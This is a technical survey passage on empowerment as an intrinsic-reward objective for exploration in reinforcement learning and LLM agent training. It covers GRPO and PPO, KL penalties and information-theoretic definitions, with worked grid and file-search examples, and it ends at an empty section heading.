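# Empowerment as an Objective for Stable and Controlled Exploration in Reinforcement Learning

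## Reinforcement learning, exploration and information

Empowerment is a measure, drawn from information theory, of how much information an agent's actions can carry into its future states. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, researchers use empowerment to reward the program for being able to influence what happens next, whether or not it has finished a task. The same reward could in principle be used to train language model agents, which act over several turns through text and tool calls, and whose training often goes wrong. Evaluating that idea requires some terms from information theory and reinforcement learning.

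### An agent looking for a file

Suppose a language model has a command line and an instruction to find last year's budget spreadsheet and report where it is. The *state* is the whole condition of the computer and the conversation at one moment. The agent sees only part of it, namely the instruction, its earlier commands and their output. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as listing a folder, searching by name or giving an answer. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent has seen into a probability for each possible action. Here the policy is the language model, and training changes its weights. The *reward* is a number, say 1 for the correct location and 0 for anything else. A complete attempt, from instruction to final answer, is a *rollout*, or trajectory.

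The *discount factor*, written $\gamma$ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive late. A rollout's total is

$$R(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t .$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, finding the file on the first action ($t=0$) is worth 1 and finding it on the fifth is worth $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, so faster searches get a higher return. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets $\gamma$ to 1 for a model that writes a single response, because the response always ends. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) keeps it below 1 for agents that act over many turns.

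Researchers have some freedom in choosing what counts as one action. Shen and colleagues treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action. The next state is then the old text plus that token, so there is no uncertainty about it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish plain text, which doesn't change the outside world, from actions such as tool calls, which fetch information or change something. For example, writing "the file is probably in Documents" leaves the disk unchanged, while running a search returns results the agent may not be able to predict.

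### Why sparse reward makes exploration hard

The file agent's reward is *sparse*, meaning it comes once, at the end, and only if the agent succeeds. An agent that stopped one folder short of the spreadsheet therefore gets the same 0 as one that printed the date forty times. Designers can add partial credit for progress, but they have to decide what counts as progress.

If each step offers ten plausible commands and only one sequence of five leads to the file, an agent choosing at random succeeds on average once in 100,000 rollouts, and it has nothing to learn from until its first success. Researchers call this the hard exploration problem. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) studies a simple version, a row of states with a reward only at the far end. Epsilon-greedy, a common strategy, usually takes the action that currently looks best and occasionally takes a random one.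 Its regret on this task, meaning the reward it forgoes compared with the best policy, grows exponentially with the number of states. The paper's own method, which treats exploration as a separate objective, needed a number of steps that grew only linearly with the number of states. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists epsilon-greedy among the classical strategies that perform poorly on hard exploration problems.

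A language model has read a great deal about file systems, so it starts with sensible guesses rather than random commands. But this knowledge also limits exploration. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model puts most of its probability on a few likely outputs, so training mostly refines what it could already do. In the paper's coding environment, the untrained model solved 69% of the problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. The best of the ordinary training methods ended at a 64% success rate, because the remaining problems never produced a success to learn from. The paper's own method reached 73%. More attempts would presumably have raised the untrained model's 69% slightly, but the new method's higher score suggests that poor search was a good part of what held the other methods back.

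Sampling actions more randomly often fails to improve exploration, because different actions can have the same outcome. For example, when Szot and colleagues had an agent operate a phone, more random sampling could make it tap different points on the same button. They had more success adding randomness to a short strategy that the model writes before it acts.

### Bonuses and penalties

An *intrinsic reward* is computed from the agent's own experience rather than from success at a task. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the computation must not use hidden properties of the environment. A small reward for each folder it opens for the first time might encourage the file agent to explore, but if the reward is too large, the agent might keep opening folders instead of doing its task. According to Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic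 perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, the main way to combine intrinsic and task rewards is a weighted sum.

A *regulariser* is a term that designers add to the training objective to restrain or shape the policy. One standard choice is the *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) offer it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* as a way to ensure enough exploration. Szot and colleagues remark that in language model training, techniques for keeping entropy high serve stability more than exploration.

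The other standard choice is a penalty for leaving a *reference policy*, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\log_2\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} .$$

If the reference policy splits its probability 50/50 between two commands and training moves the split to 80/20, the divergence is 0.28 bits. It rises steeply when training favors actions that the reference policy almost never takes. If training raises a command's probability from one in a thousand to one half, that command alone contributes about 4.5 bits.

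Joining the weighted sum of rewards to this penalty gives the general objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t^{\text{task}}+\alpha\,r_t^{\text{bonus}}\big)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over rollouts, $\alpha$ for the weight on the bonus and $\beta$ for the weight on the penalty. Empowerment would serve as the bonus. The bonus and the penalty can easily conflict. If the original model rarely issues the useful command, exploring enough to reach it increases the KL penalty.

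### How training changes the policy

The usual way to raise $J$ for a language model is a *policy-gradient* method. Let the model attempt the file search four times. One attempt succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. Adjust the weights so that the tokens in the successful attempt become slightly more probable and the tokens in the three failures slightly less. Then sample again from the new policy and repeat. Nobody has to model the file system for this to work. The probability of a rollout is a product of the policy's choices and the computer's responses, and since the responses don't depend on $\theta$ they drop out of the gradient:

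$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

(This is the form for reward alone, before adding the KL penalty.) In practice, algorithms replace the raw reward $R$ with the *advantage*, which is how much better an attempt did than expected. The two most common algorithms in language model training differ in how they estimate the expected reward.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman and colleagues, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how much reward will follow a partial attempt. PPO uses these predictions to assign a separate advantage to every token. For language models, the critic is typically about as large as the model itself, and Shen and colleagues note that it becomes numerically unstable when rewards are sparse or binary.

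Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the critic and compares attempts at the same task with one another. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

In the file example, the success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. (*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, not four.) When the reward comes only at the end, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. So if the successful attempt began with a pointless search of the downloads folder, that search becomes more likely too.

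Sparse reward is a serious problem here. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero, and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the only gradient left comes from the KL penalty. The same happens if all four succeed. An intrinsic reward would break such ties, since failed attempts can still earn different bonuses. But if the bonus is added before the division by the standard deviation, the weight $\alpha$ cancels out in a group of failures, so a bonus weighted at 0.01 has the same effect on the update as one weighted at 1.

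Both algorithms also limit the size of each update by *clipping*. They compare the new probability of an action with its probability under the policy that collected the data. Once that ratio has moved past a set margin in the direction that improves the objective, the objective stops rewarding further movement. With a margin of 0.2, a good action that had probability 0.20 gets no extra reward in the objective for rising above 0.24. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Training with clipping scored 0.82. Training with neither clipping nor a KL penalty scored −0.39, though the score was negative only because of a single task, on which the policy ended up worse than random. Clipping only removes the incentive to move further, so the ratio can still drift outside the margin, and *Optimization, Optimal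 Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns against reading it as a safety guarantee.

Clipping limits how fast the policy changes, while the KL penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. PPO for language models usually subtracts the penalty from each token's reward, while GRPO puts it directly in the objective. The penalty is optional, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a recipe for training models to use tools in mathematics, leaves it out.

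### Measuring influence in bits

The remaining terms come from information theory. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a random quantity is:

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

If the file agent chooses between two folders with equal probability, its choice has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits if the agent chooses one folder 90% of the time, and to 0 if it always chooses the same one.

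*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty that remains about one thing after another becomes known. Let $A$ be the agent's action and $S'$ the resulting state, here the folder whose contents appear on the screen. With a reliable tool, the action determines the result, so $H(S'\mid A)=0$. If the tool shows the wrong folder one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. If it shows either folder at random regardless of the command, one bit remains.

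*Mutual information* is the difference between the two, the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about the other:

$$I(A;S')=H(S')-H(S'\mid A).$$

The mutual information between action and result is high when many different results can occur and the action determines which one does. If the agent is equally likely to choose each folder, the reliable tool gives 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The random tool gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits because, although the screen changes a lot, the agent's choice does not affect how.

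Mutual information depends on the policy as well as on the tool. An agent that opens the first folder nine times in ten sends only 0.47 bits through a perfectly reliable tool, because its results hardly vary. *Channel capacity* removes that dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could achieve,

$$C=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'),$$

with the tool's behaviour held fixed. Engineers use the same quantity for the most information that a noisy telephone line can carry reliably. All figures below are in bits.

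| Tool | Choice of folder | $H(S')$ | $H(S'\mid A)$ | $I(A;S')$ | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 50/50 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reliable | 90/10 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Wrong one time in ten | 50/50 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Wrong one time in ten | 90/10 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Random | 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An entropy bonus gives an evenly split policy the same reward in the first row as in the last, even though the agent's choices have no effect in the last row. Capacity distinguishes the two cases, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later states. The question is whether rewarding this control over the future can keep exploration useful and training stable.

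## What empowerment measures

Empowerment measures how much information gets from an agent's actions to what it later perceives. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed it as a utility function (a score for how good a situation is) that designers wouldn't have to rewrite for every machine and task. The paper observes that sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank and a person's bank balance all widen the choice of what to do next. Similarly, having more moves available in the board game Othello is better on average. But the number of available actions is a poor measure of influence, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have several results.

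### The definition

Let the agent start in state $s$ and carry out $n$ actions. Its $n$-step empowerment there is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;S_n\mid s)=\max_{p(a^n)}\sum_{a^n,\,s'}p(a^n)\,p(s'\mid s,a^n)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s,a^n)}{p(s'\mid s)} .$$

$A^n$ is the sequence of $n$ actions, treated as one message, and $S_n$ is what the agent's sensors register after the last action. $p(a^n)$ is the probability of choosing each sequence, and $p(s'\mid s,a^n)$ is the probability that a given sequence leads to the reading $s'$. The second probability describes the world and the agent's body. It stays fixed while the maximum is taken over all possible choices of $p(a^n)$. The logarithm compares the probability of a reading after one particular sequence with $p(s'\mid s)$, its average probability over all sequences. If the two are always equal, the agent's actions make no difference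 and its empowerment is zero.

The original formula leaves the starting state implicit. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) makes it explicit, because the same body can have a lot of influence in one place and none in another.

Only influence that the agent can perceive counts toward its empowerment. If you can make a certain neuron fire but never sense the result, directly or indirectly, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon might notice it. Likewise, a command that changes a disk but never affects any output the file agent reads would add nothing to that agent's empowerment.

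The definition also ignores how the agent normally behaves. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell. Normal behavior can create correlations between actions and outcomes that the actions don't cause. For example, someone who opens an umbrella whenever it rains will find that open umbrellas predict wet streets, although the umbrella doesn't wet anything. Choosing the actions at random, independently of the weather, removes that correlation and leaves only the effects of the actions.

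### Counting cells on a grid

An agent on a 5-by-5 grid can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. It senses its own position, and if it walks into the outer wall, it stays where it was. Moves are deterministic, so the actions determine the final position, and the mutual information between the two is the entropy of that position. This entropy is highest when all reachable cells are equally likely. In any deterministic world, empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart, as the survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) points out.

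From the centre, the agent can reach 13 cells in two steps, which gives $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits. From a corner it can reach only 6, which gives 2.58 bits. There are 25 two-action sequences, but five of them (left then right, for example) return the agent to its starting cell. Choosing evenly among the sequences would therefore transmit 3.54 bits from the centre. Reaching the maximum of 3.70 requires choosing sequences so that each destination is equally likely.

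| Start | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |
| Middle of an edge | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 19 cells, 4.25 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 15 cells, 3.91 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |

Empowerment depends heavily on the horizon $n$. With eight steps the agent can reach the whole grid from any cell, so every cell has the same empowerment and an agent seeking it would have no reason to prefer the centre.

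Also in 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, put a box on an endless grid of this kind. On the empty grid, the agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives 5.93 bits of empowerment. An immovable box blocks some paths, so empowerment near it falls to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box, empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can now reach about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. Nobody had to tell the agent that boxes are interesting, but the result depends on which sensors the designer gives it. If they don't register the pushable box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if the box weren't there.

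### What noise takes away

Now suppose the agent stands at a fork, and one time in ten the wind blows it onto the wrong path. It still has two options, but its empowerment drops from 1 bit to 0.53, as with the file tool that shows the wrong folder one time in ten.

If a second gust further along can swap the paths again, also one time in ten, 0.32 bits remain. After five such gusts, only 0.08 bits remain. A longer horizon brings more states within reach, but it also allows more noise to weaken the effect of early choices.

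### Having options and using them

*Potential empowerment* is a property of the state and measures how much information an agent could transmit from there, whatever its policy. *Effective empowerment* measures how much the agent's policy does transmit. An agent that always stays put at the centre of the 5-by-5 grid has 3.70 bits of two-step potential empowerment but zero effective empowerment.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that seeks potential empowerment climbs to the top, where many routes are available, and stays there. An agent that maximises effective empowerment from the top walks down, taking a different trail each time, so that its choice of trail can be inferred from where it ends up. The distinction goes back at least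 to Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 doctoral thesis, but Ji and colleagues remark that modern papers don't always make it.

Their definitions use *skills*. At the start, the agent draws a code $z$ at random and keeps it for the whole rollout, and each code selects a different policy. The rollout then stops at a random time, ending at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. If $S_+$ is the state where it stops,

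$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0)=I^{\pi}(Z;S_+\mid s_0),\qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)=\max_{\pi}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0).$$

The random stopping time replaces the fixed horizon $n$. Empowerment then depends on how soon the agent can reach a place, as well as whether it can reach it, which avoids the tie in the last column of the table. In a 5-by-5 grid with $\gamma=0.95$, an average horizon of 19 steps, Ji and colleagues still found the highest potential empowerment at the centre.

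An agent can use all its options and still transmit less information than it could, because it uses them in the wrong proportions. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, one action always leads to the same place, and the other leads somewhere else only half the time. Choosing each action half the time transmits 0.311 bits. Choosing the unreliable one 40% of the time transmits 0.322 bits, the maximum.

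This makes "maximising empowerment" ambiguous. Belikov points out that nobody can literally maximise the empowerment of a state, since it is already a maximum. A policy can transmit more of what its present state allows, or it can move to states that allow more. On the hill, these two aims lead in opposite directions. According to Ji and colleagues, nobody has yet found a scalable way to maximise potential empowerment in large, continuous environments, while many skill-learning methods maximise effective empowerment or something close to it. So a result about climbing the hill may not apply to the methods people can run.

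The 2005 definition also differs from the one with skills in that Klyubin and colleagues had the agent fix its whole sequence of actions in advance, which is called *open-loop*. A skill is *closed-loop* because it can react to what happens along the way. Suppose the left and right buttons on a remote control are swapped half the time, and a light shows whether they are swapped, but only after the first step. A fixed sequence of presses has no dependable effect, so open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. A skill such as "look at the light, then press whichever button means left" works every time, so closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

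Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most settings, and open-loop empowerment is much easier to compute. Their expectation seems doubtful for an agent like the one looking for a spreadsheet, which reads the output of each command before choosing the next. Open-loop empowerment considers only action sequences fixed in advance, so it leaves out the agent's ability to adjust its search to what it finds.

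### Why empowered states are central

Researchers had long noticed that empowerment tends to be high in places that are close to everything else. In a 10-by-10 maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and was generally higher in cells with a shorter average distance to the rest of the maze. Ji and colleagues proved a theorem that formalizes this observation, but it describes how central states are in an abstract space.

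For each way of behaving from a state $s_0$, record how much of its time the agent spends in every state, counting earlier time more heavily. That gives a probability distribution $p$, which is one point in the space of possible futures. Collect the points for all possible policies and call the set $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$. Then find the compromise distribution $q$ whose largest divergence from any of them is as small as possible. That largest divergence is the potential empowerment:

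$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)=\min_{q}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s_0)}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

At a fork without wind, the agent can make the future (1, 0) or (0, 1), counting only the two paths. The best compromise is (½, ½), and each future is 1 bit from it. With the wind, the most the agent can achieve is (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), and each is 0.53 bits from the compromise. Empowerment is therefore a kind of radius, which is large where the agent's possible futures spread out widely. The equality of capacity and radius is a standard result in information theory. Ji and colleagues apply it to an agent's possible futures, extending earlier work on skill learning.

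A state can have a large radius without being physically central. In one experiment, the agent starts in a small grid with closed-off areas that it can enter only while carrying a key. Under the policy that maximises potential empowerment, the agent fetches the key and then walks to the centre of the room. The most empowered state is at the centre with the key, and the same square without the key scores lower.

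In another experiment, a wall with a narrow opening divides an 8-by-8 grid. When the agent looks only one step ahead on average, the doorway and the middle of each half all score high. When it looks 19 steps ahead, the doorway stands out. Ji and colleagues explain this by the time an agent saves in reaching a destination when it commits to a direction, which is a lot at a doorway. At a junction of four corridors, with one skill for each, an agent that picks a skill at random on every attempt needs four attempts on average to reach a particular corridor, while one that commits to the right skill needs one. The reduction, $\log_2(4/1)$, is 2 bits, which equals the empowerment at the junction.

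The experiments used tiny grids whose rules Ji and colleagues knew exactly. Even so, in the 5-by-5 grids they had to approximate $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ by sampling 500 or 1,000 random directions from each starting state. The theorem holds more generally, including in continuous worlds, but it doesn't make $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ easy to compute there.

### Preparing for an unknown goal

Being able to reach many futures seems useful to an agent that doesn't yet know its task. Salge and colleagues called this the AI Empowerment Hypothesis: empowerment gives an agent a motivation that doesn't depend on any particular task but helps with many of them. They also noted that an agent that only maximises empowerment won't go to a goal in a state with low empowerment. In the 5-by-5 grid, for example, it wouldn't collect a prize in the corner.

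Ji and colleagues tested a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which the agent moves to an empowered state first and learns its goal afterwards. The agent waits in $s_0$ with a set of skills it has already learned. Somebody then draws a reward at random for every state, and the agent uses whichever skill earns the most on average. Let $J$ be the reward it can expect, averaged over all such draws. If there are finitely many states, then

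$$J(s_0)\;\ge\;\frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s_0)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c\approx 0.80 .$$

Information here is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit (1 bit is 0.69 nats), so the agent can expect at least about half a unit of reward per nat. A state with high potential empowerment allows skills that transmit many nats, and those skills have a higher guaranteed reward.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Each state's reward is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, and with a uniform baseline no state is more likely than another to be good or bad. The proof also assumes that the agent can only choose among its existing skills, without adjusting them, and that it can recognise the best one. The theorem therefore leaves out the trial and error of finding which skill suits a new task.

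The guarantee is also loose. With two destinations that the agent can reach reliably, $J$ is 0.80, counting only the time spent at the destinations, while the guarantee is 0.34. With ten such destinations, $J$ is 4.87 and the guarantee is 1.14. Because the guarantee is only a lower bound on $J$, a state with more empowerment can still be a worse place to start.

Ji and colleagues give an example in which the state with lower empowerment has the higher expected reward. From the first state, two skills each reliably reach a different destination, which gives 1 bit of empowerment. From the second, three skills each reach their own destination 77% of the time and otherwise end up at one of the other two, which gives 0.57 bits. Yet the expected reward is 0.95 from the second state and 0.80 from the first, because having a third destination to choose from can more than make up for less reliable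 skills.

Part of that gap comes from how the paper scales its rewards. The variance of each reward grows with the number of destinations, so the three-way state also gets larger rewards. With equal variances, the three-way state does slightly worse than the other state, with an expected reward of 0.55 against 0.56. But the counterexample still works with equal variances if the skills are slightly more accurate. If each skill hits its target 80% of the time, the three-way state has 0.66 bits of empowerment and an expected reward of 0.59, so it still has less empowerment than the other state and does better.

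### Where the guarantee fails

There is no such guarantee in continuous worlds. Suppose a robot arm can stop at any of a million positions along a single millimetre, and its sensors can tell them all apart. Its choice of position then carries almost 20 bits. If the reward changes smoothly, say by at most one unit per metre, the best position can beat the worst by no more than a thousandth of a unit. A choice between two rooms ten metres apart carries only 1 bit but could change the reward by 10 units, which is 10,000 times as much. Ji and colleagues prove in general that empowerment can grow without limit while the difference it makes to any smooth reward becomes arbitrarily small.

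Real sensors are imprecise, which keeps the number of bits finite but makes the score depend heavily on sensor resolution. A better camera could raise a robot's empowerment without enabling it to do anything more useful.

The guarantee can also fail in a finite world if some rewards are more likely than others. Ji and colleagues show that their bound shrinks in proportion to how much rewards vary in the direction where they vary least. If some difference between states never affects the reward, the bound falls to zero. For example, an agent that can go to any of a thousand rooms has about 10 bits of empowerment, but its choice of room is worth nothing if all the rooms always give the same reward.

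The researchers who introduced empowerment had already described a similar case. They considered an animal that lives in permanent darkness but can produce a flash it can see. If evolution favoured empowerment, the animal would keep both its eyes and the flash, even if the flash was of no use to it. The file agent also has many actions whose effects it can observe, whether or not they are useful. It can save an empty note under any eight-letter name, and that choice alone carries 37.6 bits, while whether it has found the spreadsheet carries at most 1 bit because there are only two possible answers.

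### A bound on average reward

Two years before Ji and colleagues' paper, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, had proved another link between empowerment and reward. It concerns a person with a robot assistant that doesn't know what the person wants. They use a form of effective empowerment, namely the information that the person's current action carries about a later state, added up over time with a discount. If $\mathcal{E}$ is that total and $J$ is the person's average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, then for a discount factor close enough to 1

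$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,J .$$

The number $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the better action. It is unrelated to the penalty weight in the training objective. With $\beta=5$, an empowerment of 1 nat guarantees an average reward of at least 0.54. With $\beta=10$, the guarantee is only 0.27, so it gets weaker as the person gets better at choosing.

This is because, in the proof, the direct effect of one action fades over a very long horizon, but the action still predicts the distant future by revealing the goal that will guide everything the person does later. At the fork in the road, by contrast, information measured only the causal effect of a choice. The proof's reliance on a goal also makes the result hard to transfer to an agent rewarded for its own empowerment, since that agent may have no other goal for its actions to reveal.

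Myers and colleagues assume that any state can eventually lead to any other. A deleted file with no backup breaks this assumption. They also assume that the person's possible goals are spread uniformly over all the ways of dividing reward among states. They say the proof can accommodate other distributions, but empowerment would then need a correction term favouring the states that people are more likely to want.

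The uniform assumption is unrealistic for most environments. A folder of ten files, each either present or deleted, has 1,024 possible states, and under the assumption, the owner is equally likely to value any of them. Actual owners nearly always want all ten files, or all but one or two. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who have far fewer choices of where to go on holiday after having a child, but may want the child anyway.

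The assumption becomes more plausible if designers choose the states carefully. For example, the file agent's state could record only which of several requested files the agent has found, and ignore the names of empty notes. Most of the remaining distinctions would be ones somebody might care about, and being able to control them would be reasonable preparation for an unknown request. But choosing those distinctions takes knowledge of the task, which Klyubin and colleagues had hoped designers could do without.

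## How empowerment differs from entropy, novelty and curiosity

A designer who wants an agent to explore could reward varied actions, new places, surprising observations or new knowledge instead of control. Effective empowerment is easiest to compare with these options as the difference of two entropies. For an agent in state $s$,

$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s).$$

The first term measures the variety of futures that the agent's policy produces, and the second measures the part of that variety that its actions don't control. For skills, the code $z$ replaces the action $A$.

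Variety and predictability would each make a poor objective alone, since an agent could get variety from random noise and predictability by doing nothing. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) uses two small grid worlds where similar failures occur. In one, butterflies move at random, and an agent rewarded for prediction error chases them. The other is a maze with one exit, where an agent rewarded for avoiding surprise can stand still.

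### Four tool calls

Suppose the file agent chooses with equal probability among four tool calls. Two of them list different folders. The other two contain different typing mistakes and return the same error message. The policy entropy is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, but there are only three possible results, with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½. Their entropy is

$$\tfrac14\cdot 2+\tfrac14\cdot 2+\tfrac12\cdot 1=1.5\ \text{bits}.$$

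As on the grid, each action determines its result, so effective empowerment equals the entropy of the outcomes, 1.5 bits.

Belikov gives another way to split the same quantity, which explains the missing half bit:

$$I(A;S'\mid s)=H(A\mid s)-H(A\mid S',s).$$

Here $H(A\mid s)$ is the policy entropy, and $H(A\mid S',s)$ is the remaining uncertainty about which action the agent took, given the result. A folder listing leaves no uncertainty. The error message leaves two equally likely actions, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and it appears half the time, so the average is 0.5 bits. Subtracting that from the policy entropy of 2 bits gives 1.5 bits. In a deterministic world, empowerment equals policy entropy only if every action the agent uses has a different outcome.

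An entropy bonus and an empowerment bonus can therefore push training in opposite directions. If the agent stops using one of the faulty calls and chooses evenly among the other three, its policy entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.58, but its effective empowerment rises from 1.5 bits to 1.58, the maximum possible with these tools. The agent would still make a faulty call a third of the time, because empowerment treats an error message like any other result.

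Paraphrases work like the duplicate error. If the agent introduces each call with one of eight equally likely sentences, it adds 3 bits of token entropy without changing what the computer returns. The sentences add no empowerment as long as the designer leaves them out of the state. If the state is the whole text so far, as in Shen and colleagues' formulation, each paraphrase leads to a different state and counts as a new outcome. Any diversity score computed from an agent's transcripts could have the same problem.

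### Choices that the agent later undoes

Over several steps, an agent's own later random choices act as noise. Suppose the code $z$ sends the file agent to one of two project folders with equal probability. On the next turn, the agent randomly switches to the other folder with probability $\varepsilon$. The final folder then provides $1-H(\varepsilon)$ bits of information about the code, where $H(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of the decision to switch.

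| Chance of switching | Policy entropy over both turns | Information that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 1.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0.5 | 2 bits | 0 bits |

An entropy bonus would favour the bottom row, where the agent's original choice has no effect on where it ends up. Effective empowerment is highest in the top row, so it favours varied choices that the agent carries through.

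This holds only if the code is the message. Klyubin and colleagues' original definition treats the whole action sequence as the message, so a random switch on the second turn would count as part of the message, not as noise. Under that definition, the agent transmits 1 bit in all three rows.

An agent's first choice can determine where it ends up even if the agent later changes course. For example, an agent that always switches folders still transmits 1 bit. But sensible corrections can also reduce the information transmitted. If the agent finds the spreadsheet every time, whichever folder it tries first, every code leads to the same answer, and the final state carries no information about the code. An agent that reported the first folder it opened would transmit a full bit but be wrong half the time.

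### A noisy screen, a closet and a set of switches

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) sorts intrinsic rewards by what they use to value experience. Curiosity methods use the agent's predictions, entropy methods use the distribution of states it has visited, and empowerment uses the relationship between its choices and their outcomes. Several common rewards fit into this scheme:

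- *State coverage* is the entropy of the states the agent visits.
- A *novelty* bonus shrinks as the agent meets the same observation again, often in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for an observation met $N$ times.
- *Prediction error* is larger for observations that the agent's model considered unlikely. One version is $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave the observation.
- *Information gain* measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works.

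Three imaginary rooms illustrate the differences. In each, the agent picks one of eight actions at random at every step. The first room has a screen that shows one of eight pictures at random, whatever the agent does. The second is an empty closet where no action has any effect. The third has three lamps, each with its own switch. Each action sets all three switches, so the eight actions produce eight different patterns of light. The table gives each reward in bits per step, after the agent has had plenty of time to learn how the room works.

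| Reward | Noisy screen | Closet | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| State coverage | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Novelty | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 |
| Prediction error | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Empowerment is the only reward in the table that is high in the room with the switches and low in the other two rooms. State coverage is equally high in the rooms with the screen and the switches, because it does not depend on whether the agent caused the changes.

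An agent rewarded for prediction error will stay in front of a screen of unpredictable pictures forever, a failure that researchers call the *noisy TV problem*. An agent rewarded for novelty would do the same if the pictures never repeated. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) calls noisy regions a reliable source of both surprise and novelty. According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), researchers have moved from rewarding what surprises an agent to rewarding what it is coming to understand.

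An agent that seeks potential empowerment stays out of the closet, but one that maximises effective empowerment might learn one skill that ends in the closet and another that ends in the hall. An observer can tell which skill the agent used from where it stops, so the closet is as useful to the agent as any other destination. Methods that learn skills this way therefore do not inherently steer agents away from dead ends.

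The agent would collect 3 bits of empowerment reward per step for as long as it stayed at the switches, even though it has nothing left to learn about them. Belikov points out that an agent can score highly in a small area if it can switch among many states there. A high score therefore doesn't mean the agent has seen much of the world.

### Control without discovery

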